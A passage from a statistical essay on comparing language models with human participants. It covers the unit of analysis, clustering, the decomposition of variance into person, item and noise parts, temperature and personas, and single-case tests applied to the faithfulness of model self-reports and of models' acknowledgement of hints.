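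The hundred characters are best counted as items. Language models generated most of the list, which could easily have been longer or different, and the results are meant to apply to other decisions of the same kind. The 500 weights therefore come in 100 clusters of five. For the tuned GPT-4o's 0.54, Plunkett and colleagues give a 95% interval from 0.47 to 0.62, about what 500 independent weights would produce. In the worst case, where each cluster is worth only one independent weight, the interval would run from about 0.37 to 0.71, still well above the untuned model's 0.10.

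The claim that trained models match people depends more on the unit of analysis. If each character counts as a person, we need to compare the human 0.80 with the average of the 100 characters' separate correlations. The paper doesn't report that average, and given the pooled figure, it could be above or below 0.80.

If each model counts as one person, the sample is two models, both from the same developer. A score of about 0.75 would put either model well inside the human range. This is decent evidence that a language model can report its decision weights as accurately as an ordinary person, but two related models aren't enough to show that trained models usually do.

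If the characters are items, the natural comparison is between pooled figures. The trained models' 0.74 and 0.75 match or exceed the human slopes of 0.65, 0.74 and 0.52. Without the people who used one attribute, the human slopes fall to 0.44, 0.58 and 0.43. Even the models without introspection training are in that range. So the models do better on this comparison than on the one in the paper.

However, the tasks differ in ways that no choice of unit can fix. Introspection training, which the people did not receive, showed the models correct reports for other characters. But the people could remember the 100 choices they had just made, while the models had no choices in view. Human accuracy also depends heavily on the task, as the drop from homes to films suggests. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares people's stated priorities with the AI replies they reward. On average,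 the two were almost unrelated when attributes were scored by measurable features of the text, but positively related when they were scored by other participants' perceptions.

### Retrieving a stored description

A model might report its weights accurately without examining how it chooses. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices could change how the model chooses condos and, separately, store a description of Macbeth's taste that the model retrieves when asked. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) discusses this general problem, in which an intervention produces an accurate report that does not depend on the state it describes.

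Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise the same possibility about the fine-tuned models and note that Plunkett and colleagues acknowledged it. They say the experiment has strong controls against guessing from the input. But they argue that introspection in the strong sense also requires the model to represent its own internal states as such, and that accurate reports alone can't show that it does.

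This is a serious objection to calling the reports introspective, but they could still be faithful, because a stored description is faithful if it happens to be right. That faithfulness would be fragile, since later training could change the choices without changing the description. The objection also strengthens the case for treating the characters as items, because if the model is retrieving 100 descriptions from one course of training, the experiment resembles a memory test with 100 questions.

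People may do something similar. A participant who decides at the start to choose by price can remember that rule. Morris and colleagues showed other people all of a participant's choices and paid them to infer the weights accurately. These observers' average correlations were lower than the participants' own by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. So the participants knew something that their choices did not reveal, but that knowledge could have been a remembered rule.

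Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for evidence inside a network. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on choices for 100 characters, but not on reports, and saved copies during training. The average correlation between reports and choices was 0.25 in an early copy, which chose well but reported badly, and 0.83 in a later copy.

They then added small sets of parameters, called adapters, to both copies. Each adapter learned the preferences of one new character, and both copies used the same 32 characters. For each adapter, they estimated which parts mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The similarity between the two patterns averaged 0.34 on the later copy and 0.08 on the early one. The greater overlap suggests that the later copy's choices and reports draw more on the same information, which is some evidence against the reports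 coming from a completely separate description.

The 95% interval for the difference in similarity runs from 0.16 to 0.36. Its sample is the 32 characters, but every faithful adapter is attached to one saved copy and every unfaithful adapter to the other. A claim about faithful and unfaithful models in general would therefore rest on only one model of each kind. Atkinson and colleagues are careful to describe their aim as a controlled comparison between specific copies.

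### What averaging the reports hides

The later copy's 0.83 is an average of correlations within characters, so it is more comparable to the human 0.80 than Plunkett's pooled figures are. The copy also reached 0.83 without training on reports. But Atkinson and colleagues tried 15 combinations of training settings and kept the one with the best average of decision performance and faithfulness at an intermediate point. The 0.83 therefore comes from settings chosen partly for faithfulness, while the human 0.80 is the average of a whole sample.

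Their experiments with Google's Gemma-4 show how much such a choice can matter. Among runs that learned the characters' choices equally well, faithfulness was either at least 0.8 or at most 0.3, and the larger Gemma model produced runs of both kinds. If each trained network counts as a person, these people differ widely, and an interval calculated from the 100 characters in one run would not reflect that difference.

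The 0.83 also depends on averaging 24 reports for each character, whereas Plunkett and colleagues averaged ten. Suppose two reports about the same character correlate at $\rho$, and a single report correlates with the actual weights at $r_1$. If the reports differ only by independent noise, the average of $m$ reports has a correlation of

$$r_m = r_1 \Big/ \sqrt{\frac{1 + (m-1)\rho}{m}}.$$

The numerator inside the square root is the design effect again, because repeated reports also form a cluster. Neither paper gives $\rho$, so the table shows what the published scores would imply for a single report at several assumed values of $\rho$.

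| Correlation between two reports | Single report behind 0.83 (24 averaged) | Single report behind 0.75 (10 averaged) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

If the reports are erratic, a user who asks once will get a much less accurate answer than the published score suggests. Morris's participants described their weights in three formats but went through the questions only once, so the single-report figure is the fairer comparison. The average still shows how much information about the weights a researcher can recover by asking repeatedly.

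Averaging could also remove real variation in the weights. Each prompt shows a different pair of options, and a model may give noise more weight when both condos are beside a motorway. A report that changes with the options might then be more faithful to that decision than the average is. The regression can't detect this because it assumes the same weights for every decision.

Averaging across characters also hides how faithfulness is distributed among them. Atkinson and colleagues note that the early copy's faithfulness varied considerably from character to character around its mean of 0.25. The copy might report every character's weights poorly, or a quarter of them perfectly and the rest at random. The observed spread doesn't show which is true, because correlations based on five attributes vary a lot by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.5 when the true correlation is zero. Reducing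 that variation would require more attributes per character rather than more reports.

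## Spread across samples, personas and models compared with spread across people

Samples from one model often differ, as do the answers of different people, so a researcher might use the model's spread to estimate the human one. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (Brousse and Radpour, 2026) compared the two directly. It used 60 short sentences like "Even Mike can bake a cake", which suggests that Mike isn't much of a cook, and "Only Mike can bake a cake", which suggests that he is a good one. A group of 108 people rated the ability of the person described from 1 to 5, each using one of four layouts of the scale. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, rated every sentence 20 times in every layout at a temperature of 1, giving 4,800 ratings.

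People gave "even" sentences an average of 2.07 and "only" sentences an average of 4.31. The model's averages were 1.41 and 5.00, so it got the direction of the difference right but exaggerated its size. All 2,400 of the model's ratings of "only" sentences were 5, the top of the scale, while people disagreed. When Brousse and Radpour varied the temperature from 0 to 2 for some of the sentences, the model's ratings hardly changed.

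### Raising the temperature

Temperature rescales the preferences a model already has. If the model favours rating $a$ over rating $b$ by odds of $p_a/p_b$ at a temperature of 1, then at temperature $T$ the odds are

$$\left(\frac{p_a}{p_b}\right)^{1/T}.$$

A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds of one rating over another. Odds of a million to one become a thousand to one, and 20 samples are still unanimous 98% of the time. Odds of a thousand to one become about 32 to one, and nearly half of all batches of 20 include a different rating. A model that hardly varies at a temperature of 2 must therefore have extremely lopsided odds to begin with.

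Studies commonly find that raising a model's temperature does not make its answers vary as much as people's do. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) compared models' word associations with those of 100 people and found less variety in the models at every temperature. The largest model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, barely varied even at a temperature of 2. Higher temperatures also made the associations less like typical human ones. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) asked models for ratings and found that a higher temperature mostly made the replies longer and less tidy, while the ratings stayed much the same.

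Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) had the same problem in an early attempt to treat samples as participants, *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*. They ran GPT-3.5 about 1,000 times on each of 14 psychology studies, but couldn't analyse six of them because nearly every run gave the same answer. In one of the six, 99.6% of the runs identified as politically conservative. When the researchers reversed the order of the options, 99.3% identified as liberal.

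Some models vary more than others. *CogGym* (2026), a benchmark that compares human and machine cognition, sampled each model repeatedly at a temperature of 1 and measured how much of the human variability on each item the samples recovered. GPT-5.2 recovered 72%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38%, Gemma 4 14% and Claude Opus 10%. With a little tuning, a model could conceivably reach 100%.

The model's samples still wouldn't behave like individuals. If each sample starts in a fresh context, the randomness that temperature adds to one answer doesn't carry over to the next, so a run that rates Mike's baking generously is no more likely than any other run to be generous about the next person. Averaging over enough sentences would remove the differences between runs, but people would still differ because some are generous raters in general.

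There is also evidence that some models vary too much. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, gave people and models personality questionnaires several times. They found that the models' scores fluctuated significantly more and that the models' answers changed more with the wording of the questions. But if a person's scores fluctuated from test to test, we would call her inconsistent and still count her as one person.

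### Splitting an answer into parts

We can separate these kinds of variation by writing the answer of person $p$ to item $i$ on occasion $t$ as

$$y_{pit} = \mu_i + \theta_p + \gamma_{pi} + \varepsilon_{pit}.$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average human answer to the item, and $\theta_p$ is the person's general tendency to answer higher or lower than others. The person-by-item term $\gamma_{pi}$ is the person's lasting reaction to this item, and $\varepsilon_{pit}$ is noise that changes between occasions. If the average rating of Mike's baking is 4.3, a woman might rate it 3 because she is a harsh rater, because she thinks anyone can bake a cake, or because she misread the sentence. Only the first two reasons would affect her rating next month, and only the first would affect her rating of someone else's swimming.

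If the three terms are independent, the variances $\sigma_\theta^2$, $\sigma_\gamma^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ follow from three quantities that an experimenter can measure:

- The variance of people's answers to one item is $\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_\gamma^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2$.
- The covariance between one person's answers to the same item on two occasions is $\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_\gamma^2$.
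- The covariance between one person's answers to two different items, after subtracting the item means, is $\sigma_\theta^2$.

An experimenter who asks each person each question only once cannot calculate the covariance between occasions. She can estimate $\sigma_\theta^2$ from the other items, but $\sigma_\gamma^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ appear only as a sum, and a larger sample doesn't separate them. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, has 14,400 scores but only one for each combination of writer, task and scoring method, so it has to treat the three-way interaction as part of the error.

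| Data | What the experimenter can separate |
|---|---|
| One answer from each person to one item | Nothing, only the sum of all three parts |
| One answer from each person to each of many items | The person part; person-by-item and noise stay combined |
| Two answers from each person to each of many items | All three parts |
| Many samples of one model on each of many items | Sampling noise only |
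| Many samples of each of many models on each of many items | All three parts, with models in place of people |

The fourth row describes the typical model study. The average of a model's samples on an item estimates $\mu_i + \theta_m + \gamma_{mi}$, where $\mu_i$ is the average over some population of models, and $\theta_m$ and $\gamma_{mi}$ are that model's deviations from that average. With only one model, these three terms can't be separated. The spread of the samples around their average estimates $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ but not the other two variances, however many samples there are.

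### How much of the human spread lasts

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, estimated all three parts for people. Their data came from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey in which about 2,000 Americans answered more than 500 questions and later answered some of them again. Using 49 of the repeated items and a median gap of about four weeks, they divided the variance of people's deviations from the item means as follows:

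| Part | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Person | 6.4% |
| Person-by-item | 54.8% |
| Noise | 38.8% |

So 61.2% of the variation is stable, and most of that stable variation is specific to the question. We can predict a good deal about someone's answer to a given item from how she answered it last month, but little from knowing that she usually answers higher than others.

Sampling a model repeatedly imitates only the noise in people's answers, and it may produce too little of that noise. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), GPT-5-mini answered repeatedly as the same persona, a description of a person placed in the prompt. The variance between its runs was about 12% of the variance among real people that the persona left unexplained. If at least 39% of that human variance is noise, as it is in the survey data, the variance between the model's runs was less than a third of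 the variance due to people's own inconsistency.

Giving the model different personas is more promising, because a persona can affect every answer. Ahn and colleagues tested this in four datasets, mostly with predictions that earlier researchers had released. In the survey data, GPT-4.1-mini predicted each person's answers to the 49 items from that person's earlier records, which excluded those answers. It recovered about a third of the stable person part and a tenth of the person-by-item part.

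This weakness is hard to see in ordinary accuracy scores. On a 100-point measure of accuracy, the model scored 72.7, not far below the 81.6 that people scored when their own earlier answers were used as the predictions. But a rule that ignored differences between people and predicted the average answer to each question for everyone scored 75.6.

### Matching the amount of spread

Ahn and colleagues also examined a model that came close to the human spread. Peng and colleagues had run 19 new studies with people from the same pool and used GPT-4.1 to predict the participants' answers from their records. They had also fine-tuned a copy of the model on the participants' earlier survey answers. Fine-tuning raised the standard deviation of the predictions from 63% to 93% of the human figure on the median item. But the person-by-item signal that the predictions recovered fell from 4.31 to 1.71 percentage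 points of the variance in people's deviations.

The participants in these studies answered each question once, so Ahn and colleagues had to use the 61.2% from the survey to estimate the available signal at 47.8 points. By that estimate, recovery fell from about 9% of the available signal to less than 4%. The survey figure may be off, but the fall doesn't depend on it. In the survey data, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini also recovered less than the original model, 0.52 points against 5.67.

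Predictions can match the spread of people's ratings without matching any individual's rating. If three people give ratings of 1, 3 and 5, the predictions 5, 1 and 3 have the same mean and standard deviation but are wrong for all three people. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 also got the means wrong. The average distance between its item means and the human ones rose from 8.6 to 20.3 on a 100-point scale.

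All the GPT-4.1 predictions in this comparison were made at temperature zero, so the extra spread came from differences between personas, and a second run would probably have reproduced most of it. Fine-tuning seems to have produced simulated people who differed from one another fairly consistently, and about as much as real people do, but who mostly didn't match the individuals they were meant to simulate.

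A researcher who only wants to know how much people differ doesn't need each simulated person to match a real one. But she does need the simulated variance to divide between person, person-by-item and noise in the same proportions as the human variance, and the spread on each item doesn't show whether it does. If she shuffled the simulated answers among the personas separately for each item, every item would keep its mean and spread, but the person component would fall to about zero.

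Some evidence suggests that detailed personas err in the opposite direction to temperature, by being too consistent. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) built simulations of real people from interviews with them. The paper's current version uses Claude Opus 5.5 to simulate 200 participants twice and compares the two runs with the same participants' own answers two weeks apart.

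| | Simulations, two runs | People, two weeks apart |
|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey, same answer | 96% | 80% |
| Big Five personality items, same answer | 92% | 58% |
| Economic games, correlation across people | 0.84 | 0.44 |

Unlike samples from an identical prompt, these simulations are stable individuals, which is a reason to count them separately. But a study of heterogeneity would go wrong if it used them to estimate how much of the variance between people is stable. In the economic games, less than half of that variance lasted two weeks, while an estimate from the simulations would be more than four-fifths.

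### A hundred models in place of a hundred people

A researcher could also use many different models as her population. Each model has its own weights, so the models can differ in lasting ways. Those differences may not be large enough, or of the right kind, to stand in for differences between people.

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, gave 105 models 96 requests for a single word, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. Of the answers to the tree request, 95% were "oak". For 14 categories, Parikh could compare the models with a full distribution of human answers. Parikh counted each model once, by its most frequent answer, so that its own sampling noise would not count as diversity.

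| 14 categories | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the most popular answer | 75% | 34% |
| Effective number of answers | 2.2 | 8.9 |

The effective number is the number of equally popular answers that would be as diverse as the observed ones. Models and people had the same favourite in only five of the 14 categories, although 92% of the models' votes went to answers that some person had also given. Parikh notes that this was not a matched experiment. The human figures come from American undergraduates around 2004, who listed as many examples as they could, and Parikh used the first one on each list. A broader group of people would probably have given more varied answers, which would widen the gap.

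The models weren't always the more uniform group, and people who share their circumstances can also give similar answers. When asked to name a country, 66% of the students chose their own, the United States. The models chose it twice in 820 answers and spread their other choices over Japan, France and Canada.

Each model answered each question several times, so the census can separate lasting differences from noise. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese and mango as its fruit in all eight runs, which is the equivalent of a person-by-item effect. WizardLM-2, an older open model, also gave many unusual answers, but it mostly gave common ones when Parikh requested a temperature of zero. A researcher who took only one answer from each model would judge both original and miss this difference.

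Requesting a temperature of zero wouldn't have separated the two kinds everywhere, since 47 of the 105 services seemed to ignore the request. Repeated sampling works regardless of that setting. The models also form families, so they count as fewer than 105 independent cases. Of the 93 models with relatives on the panel, 56 gave answers closest to a relative's, compared with about 43 expected from how often and how far each model's answers differ from the common ones.

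Qiu, Brisebois and Sun (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?*, combined personas with a panel of models. In their human data, 106 people had a minute each to say as many words beginning with F as they could, and together produced 476 different words. The researchers prompted each model 106 times, each time with the age, education and word count of a real participant. The most varied model they analysed, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, produced 226 different words. They also made 1,000 mixtures in which each simulated participant came from a randomly chosen model. These averaged 179 different words, and the best reached 214.

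So mixing models was less effective than picking the most varied one. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to overlapping vocabularies. In an average pair of models, the one with the larger vocabulary used 74% of the words that the other used. Parikh's results suggest that some of the uniformity comes from training on example responses. During that stage, the share of answers from an open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, that matched the panel's favourite rose from 23% to 54%, and it changed little afterwards.

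### When simulated spread is good enough

The case for simulated populations is stronger than these results may suggest, because many studies don't need individuals. Ahn and colleagues report that GPT-3's predictions for four attitude questions in an American election survey had 99% of the human standard deviation on the median item. Four questions are very few, but here personas alone reproduced the amount of spread.

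Personas also do better when the record is relevant to the question. On ten items about support for particular policies, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 13.4 points of person-by-item signal, roughly a quarter of the signal available. On the 29 items outside that task, it recovered 0.4 of about 50 points.

Developers can train a model to reproduce the spread of people's answers. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) describes Chiron, which is trained on sets of invented respondents. All the respondents in one experimental condition share a prompt but give different answers, which the developers adjust until the mean and standard deviation match those of a published human study. The developers say that repeated sampling from the model can then recover both the spread within a condition and the effect of the treatment.

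If one output contains a respondent's answers to a whole questionnaire, those answers can be related to one another as one person's are, so each sample may have a person part. But another sample from the same prompt is a new respondent, and the experimenter can't ask the old one again. The person-by-item part therefore can't be separated from the noise, just as in a human survey that asks everything once.

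Some uses need only the total variance, such as planning a between-subject study, where the number of participants required is proportional to it. Lin warns that putting a model's overly uniform answers into the usual formula gives a sample size that is far too small. If the simulated standard deviation is 63% of the human one, a study planned for 100 people per group would actually need about 252. At 93%, it would need 116, so the fine-tuning described above would fix most of this problem. The plan would still need a realistic estimate of the effect size, and a model whose averages are 20 points off is a doubtful source for one.

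Planning a within-subject study requires the correlation between each person's answers as well as the total spread. If the same person answers an item in both conditions, the variance of the difference is $2\sigma^2(1-r)$, where $r$ is the correlation between the two answers. With the survey's $r$ of 0.61, that is $0.78\sigma^2$. Independent samples have an $r$ of zero, which gives $2\sigma^2$. A researcher who based her sample size on independent simulated answers would recruit about 2.6 times as many people as she needed, even if the simulation matched the total human spread perfectly.

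### Spread in a yes-or-no measure

Acknowledgement of a hint is usually a yes-or-no outcome, which makes its spread even less informative than the spread of ratings. If 30% of people acknowledge a hint, the variance is $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$, whether the same 30% would acknowledge it every time or everyone has a 30% chance on each occasion. A model that acknowledges the hint in 30% of its samples also has a variance of 0.21. Matching the human variance on any one item therefore shows only that the model's rate matches the human rate or its mirror image (here, 70%).

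Researchers can't distinguish the two imaginary towns if they collect only one answer per person. The stockings study avoids this problem only because nobody mentioned position, and a rate of zero means there is no variation.

Personas raise a further difficulty that doesn't arise with opinions. Suppose an experimenter prompts a model to answer as a retired nurse, adds a professor's opinion to the question, and gets an explanation that doesn't mention the professor. The model may have correctly predicted that a nurse would follow the professor and not say so. Or the opinion may have swayed the model itself, and the explanation omits it as it would without a persona. The output is the same in both cases. A model that simulated people perfectly would acknowledge influences as often as they do, so the comparison would show no gap in faithfulness. Its explanations without a persona might still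 be much more or much less faithful than people's.

The best available evidence of lasting differences between people comes from choice blindness studies. Wu's totals imply an intraclass correlation of 0.19 to 0.44 for objecting to swaps, and Grassi and colleagues' totals imply about 0.57. These figures correspond to the share of variance due to the person. The remainder combines person-by-item variance with noise, because each person saw each swapped pair only once. The figures are far above the 6.4% in the survey data.

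That could mean people differ more in their readiness to speak up than in how they fill in surveys. But the swaps in one experiment are similar, while the survey items cover many subjects, and similar items make any tendency look more general. People who detect one swap may also become suspicious of later ones, which would raise the figure. Neither number is a safe estimate for planted hints.

Differences among models seem to depend heavily on the hint. Young found that GPT-OSS-120B had the second-highest acknowledgement rate overall, but when a hint about its own earlier answer swayed it, it acknowledged the hint only 16.7% of the time. For Step-3.5-Flash, the rate on that hint was 13.9%. We would expect this if much of the stable variation is specific to the item, with no general level of candour that carries over from one hint to the next. However, because Young used single runs, we can't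 tell how often any of these acknowledgements would recur.

### Asking the same people twice

To estimate how much people differ in acknowledging hints, an experimenter would need to give the same people the same hinted questions on at least two occasions and collect an explanation each time. She would compare their explanations with those of several models, each sampled several times on the same questions.

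A simple calculation can split the variance in acknowledgement into person, person-by-item and noise shares. Suppose that, in an invented dataset, people acknowledge each hint 50% of the time, so the variance is 0.25. When the same person answers the same question twice, they acknowledge the hint both times in 40% of cases. Independent answers would give 25%, so the covariance is 0.15 and the stable share is $0.15/0.25 = 60\%$, which leaves 40% for noise. If one person acknowledges both of two different hints 27% of the time, the covariance between items is 0.02 and the person share is 8%. Subtracting the person share from the stable share leaves 52% for person-by-item.

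The same calculation goes wrong when one model replaces all the people. Suppose the average rate of acknowledgement is again 50%, and two fresh samples on the same question both contain an acknowledgement 40% of the time. Since there is only one model, the excess over the 25% expected by chance comes from differences between questions. A researcher who treated the samples as people and the questions as interchangeable would report that 60% of the variance is stable, and might mistake it for differences between respondents.

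There are several practical problems on the human side:

- **Missing answers.** Only hint-influenced answers count. If hints sway people 60% of the time, 20 questions yield about 12 usable answers per session. Somewhere between 7 and 12 of the questions will be usable in both sessions, depending on whether the same hints sway the same person twice.
- **Uncertain influence.** The experimenter still can't tell whose answers the hint changed, but she can limit the damage by keeping only questions on which almost nobody in an unhinted group picks the target.
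- **Memory.** Someone who remembers her first explanation may repeat it, which would inflate the stable share. The experimenter also can't reveal the purpose of the hints until the last session is over.

The required sample sizes are manageable. If the true person share is 20%, 100 people with 12 usable answers each would give an estimate within about 6 percentage points, by the standard formula for normally distributed scores. The second session is needed to separate person-by-item variation from noise. Sampling 30 models ten times on each of 20 questions would produce 6,000 outputs. The two designs don't match perfectly, because a person changes over a month in ways that a model does not change in a fresh context, and the experimenter can usually adjust a model's noise by changing the temperature.

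No published dataset seems to show how acknowledgement varies across people. On the machine side, *Thought Branches* (2025) comes close by resampling a model's reasoning on hinted questions, but it studies how the sentences that a hint encourages shift the final answer, not how acknowledgement varies between models. Parikh's census fully crosses models, items and samples, but its data are about trees and cheeses, not acknowledgement.

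*When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) compares how well people and models that process images follow their own stated rules for using colour words, a property close to faithfulness. Its main human test compares a group who stated their rule first with a group who stated it last, and their averages were 60.05 and 51.84 (p = 0.024). This is a difference between groups. Testing whether some people reliably follow their rules and others reliably don't would require a second session with the same people.

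Twin-2K-500 has the right structure of people, items and occasions. It includes experiments on known influences, such as anchoring, in which an arbitrary number pulls people's estimates towards it. But it recorded only the estimates, not what participants thought had affected them. A similar survey would provide most of the missing human data if it asked participants after each such question whether the number had influenced their answer, and asked again a month later.

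## One faithfulness gap tested four ways

Until someone collects such data, an invented dataset can show how much a significance test depends on the unit of analysis. Suppose that 100 people each answer 10 hinted questions. On average they acknowledge the hint 40% of the time, and their individual rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. One model answers 100 hinted questions 20 times each. It acknowledges the hint in 25% of its outputs, and the intraclass correlation within questions is 0.6. For now, these rates include every answer, whether or not the hint influenced it.

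The faithfulness gap is 15 points, or 0.15. The table tests it in four ways.

| What the test counts | Standard error of the gap | Result | p | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer | 0.018 | z = 8.2 | below 0.0001 | Do the two rates differ, if all 3,000 answers are independent? |
| People and questions | 0.040 | z = 3.8 | 0.0001 | Does this model acknowledge hints less often than the average person, on questions like these? |
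| The model as one case among people | 0.201 | t = −0.75 | 0.46 | Would a person with the model's score be unusual? |
| The model as one of many models | 0.155 | z = 0.97 | 0.33 | Do models in general acknowledge hints less often than people? |

### Counting answers, then people and questions

A yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$ has a variance of $p(1-p)$. If all the answers are independent, the standard error of the gap is

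$$\sqrt{\frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{1000} + \frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{2000}} = 0.0183,$$

and $z = 0.15/0.0183 = 8.2$. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a trillion studies. The calculation would be right for 1,000 people who each answered one question of their own and a model that answered 2,000 different questions once. For the data as described, it is a mistake that Didenko and colleagues trace to the ecologist Hurlbert, who called it "sacrificial pseudoreplication".

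The second test uses people as the units on one side and questions on the other. The standard error of the human average is $0.20/\sqrt{100} = 0.020$. The model's design effect is 12.4, as in the earlier example with 100 questions and 20 samples of each, so its standard error is

$$\sqrt{12.4 \times \frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{2000}} = 0.0341.$$

The two standard errors combine to $\sqrt{0.020^2 + 0.0341^2} = 0.0395$, which gives $z = 3.8$. The 95% interval for the gap is 7 to 23 percentage points, which is good evidence that this model acknowledges hints less often than the average person does.

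Clustering raises the standard error much more for the model (from 0.0097 to 0.0341) than for humans (from 0.0155 to 0.020). The model accounts for about three-quarters of the variance of the gap, even though it provides two-thirds of the answers.

More samples would hardly help. With unlimited samples of the same 100 questions, the model's standard error would fall only to

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.1875}{100}} = 0.0335,$$

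and $z$ would still be 3.8. Spreading the existing 2,000 outputs over 200 questions would lower the standard error to 0.0245 and raise $z$ to 4.7.

### The model as one case

Neuropsychologists often need to compare one patient with a small group of healthy people. Crawford and Howell (1998) devised a test for this in *Comparing an Individual's Test Score Against Norms Derived From Small Samples*. For a single score $x$ and a control group of $n$ people with mean $M$ and standard deviation $s$,

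$$t = \frac{x - M}{s\sqrt{1 + 1/n}},$$

with $n - 1$ degrees of freedom. Under the square root, the 1 allows for differences between individuals and the $1/n$ for uncertainty about the group's mean. In the invented data,

$$t = \frac{0.25 - 0.40}{0.20\sqrt{1.01}} = -0.75,$$

and $p$ is about 0.46. *A taste for words and sounds*, a case study of synaesthesia that uses the test, gives its null hypothesis as the claim that the single score comes from the same distribution as the controls' scores. For the model, this means that 25% is the kind of score a person from this population might get. We would expect about 23% of people to score even lower.

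An ordinary one-sample t-test on the same figures gives −7.5, which is ten times as large. The CBU statistics Wiki's *Comparing a single (patient) score to controls* explains that the ordinary test treats the single score as a constant, while Crawford and Howell's gives it the same variance as the controls. The ordinary test checks whether people's true average could be 25%, and it clearly couldn't. But a score can be below average without being unusually low for one person, which is what Crawford and Howell's test checks.

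The adjustment for $n$ matters most in small groups. With five controls, a score two standard deviations below their mean has a p-value of 0.046 if we treat it as a z-score and 0.14 if we use Crawford and Howell's test. With 100 controls the adjustment is negligible, so the result depends almost entirely on $s$.

In this dataset, $s$ is too large for a fair comparison, because each person's rate comes from only ten answers. Someone with a true rate of 40% would score 20% or less about one time in six by chance. If each person's answers are independent given her general rate, chance accounts for more than half of the variance in people's scores, and their true rates have a standard deviation of only 0.13. Chance affects the model's score much less, because it is based on 2,000 outputs. Compared with people's true rates, the model has a $t$ of about −1.1 and a p-value of 0.28. It is still not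 unusual, but it is less typical than the standard calculation suggests.

The test can detect a difference when the case is far enough from the group. In Wu's choice blindness study, people objected to 9% of the swaps on average. Based on the published totals, the standard deviation of their individual rates was between 18 and 22 points. The model that accepted false attributions most often accepted only 33% of them. Comparing the other 67% with the human average of 9% gives a $t$ between 2.6 and 3.2. Even this model would be unusual among the people in the study, though the test assumes a roughly normal distribution and 39 of the 50 people objected to none of the swaps.

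### One draw from many models

The single-case test uses the variance between people. A claim about language models in general requires the variance between models, which one model can't provide, however often we sample it. If we assume that models' true rates have a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error of the gap becomes

$$\sqrt{0.15^2 + 0.0341^2 + 0.020^2} = 0.155,$$

and $z = 0.97$. The 95% interval runs from −15 to 45 points, so models could on average be moderately more candid than people or far less candid.

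The assumed standard deviation of 0.15 between models accounts for 94% of the variance in this calculation. The gap would be significant at the 5% level only if that standard deviation were below about 0.066. Young's results suggest that it is larger, since the overall rates of the 12 models have a standard deviation of 0.14. But 12 models give only a rough estimate. If rates are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the standard deviation is about 0.10 to 0.24, which would put $z$ between 0.6 and 1.4.

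The p-value would fall quickly if more models were tested. Seven models with an average of 25% and the same spread, each given its own questions, would bring it just below 0.05. With so few models, the choice of method also matters. Didenko and colleagues cite a common threshold of about 50 clusters for methods that correct standard errors for clustering, and warn that tests on 11 to 20 models can produce false positives 8% to 12% of the time when the nominal rate is 5%.

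*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses a design that can estimate the variance between models. Each of 12 models responded 100 times to each of 10 versions of a request for uses of a plastic bottle. The table breaks down the variance in the originality and number of ideas.

| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
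|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model-by-prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated samples | 10.6% | 33.7% |

For originality, the variance between models was about four times the variance between repeated samples. A researcher who sampled only one model would have missed the variance between models.

Haase and colleagues report an interval of 40.3% to 41.6% for the model share for originality, which seems very precise for a study of 12 models. They calculated it by resampling responses within each combination of model and prompt, so the 12 models stayed the same each time. If we treat the models as a sample from a larger population with normally distributed effects, and hold the other parts fixed, the share could range from about 26% to 67%.

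### Placing people among the models

With enough models, a researcher can also ask where people fall in the distribution of models. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open-weight models on stories in which one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it. The first character sees the move in some stories but not in others. The model then completes a sentence about where that character thinks the object is or will look for it. The human data came from 613 people who each completed one story, so the human effects are differences between groups.

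Both people and models were more likely to name the original location after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". The human wording effect was at the 49th percentile of the models' effects. Crawford and Howell's formula, with the 41 models as the controls and the human effect as the single case, gives a $t$ of about 0.2.

The other effect, how much it mattered whether the character had seen the move, was larger in people than in any of the 41 models. If the human result were another draw from the same distribution as the models' results, it would be the largest in about one in 42 studies. But the models come from only five families. If models within a family were near copies of one another, the human result would be the largest in about one in six studies.

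Trott and colleagues used these results to ask which human abilities could come from exposure to language alone. If a single model trained only on text produces an effect as large as the human one, then text is enough to produce it. Showing that text isn't enough is much harder, because an untested model might produce the effect. Trott and colleagues limit their claims to the models they sampled, which didn't include the leading closed ones.

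### What a mixed-effects model adds

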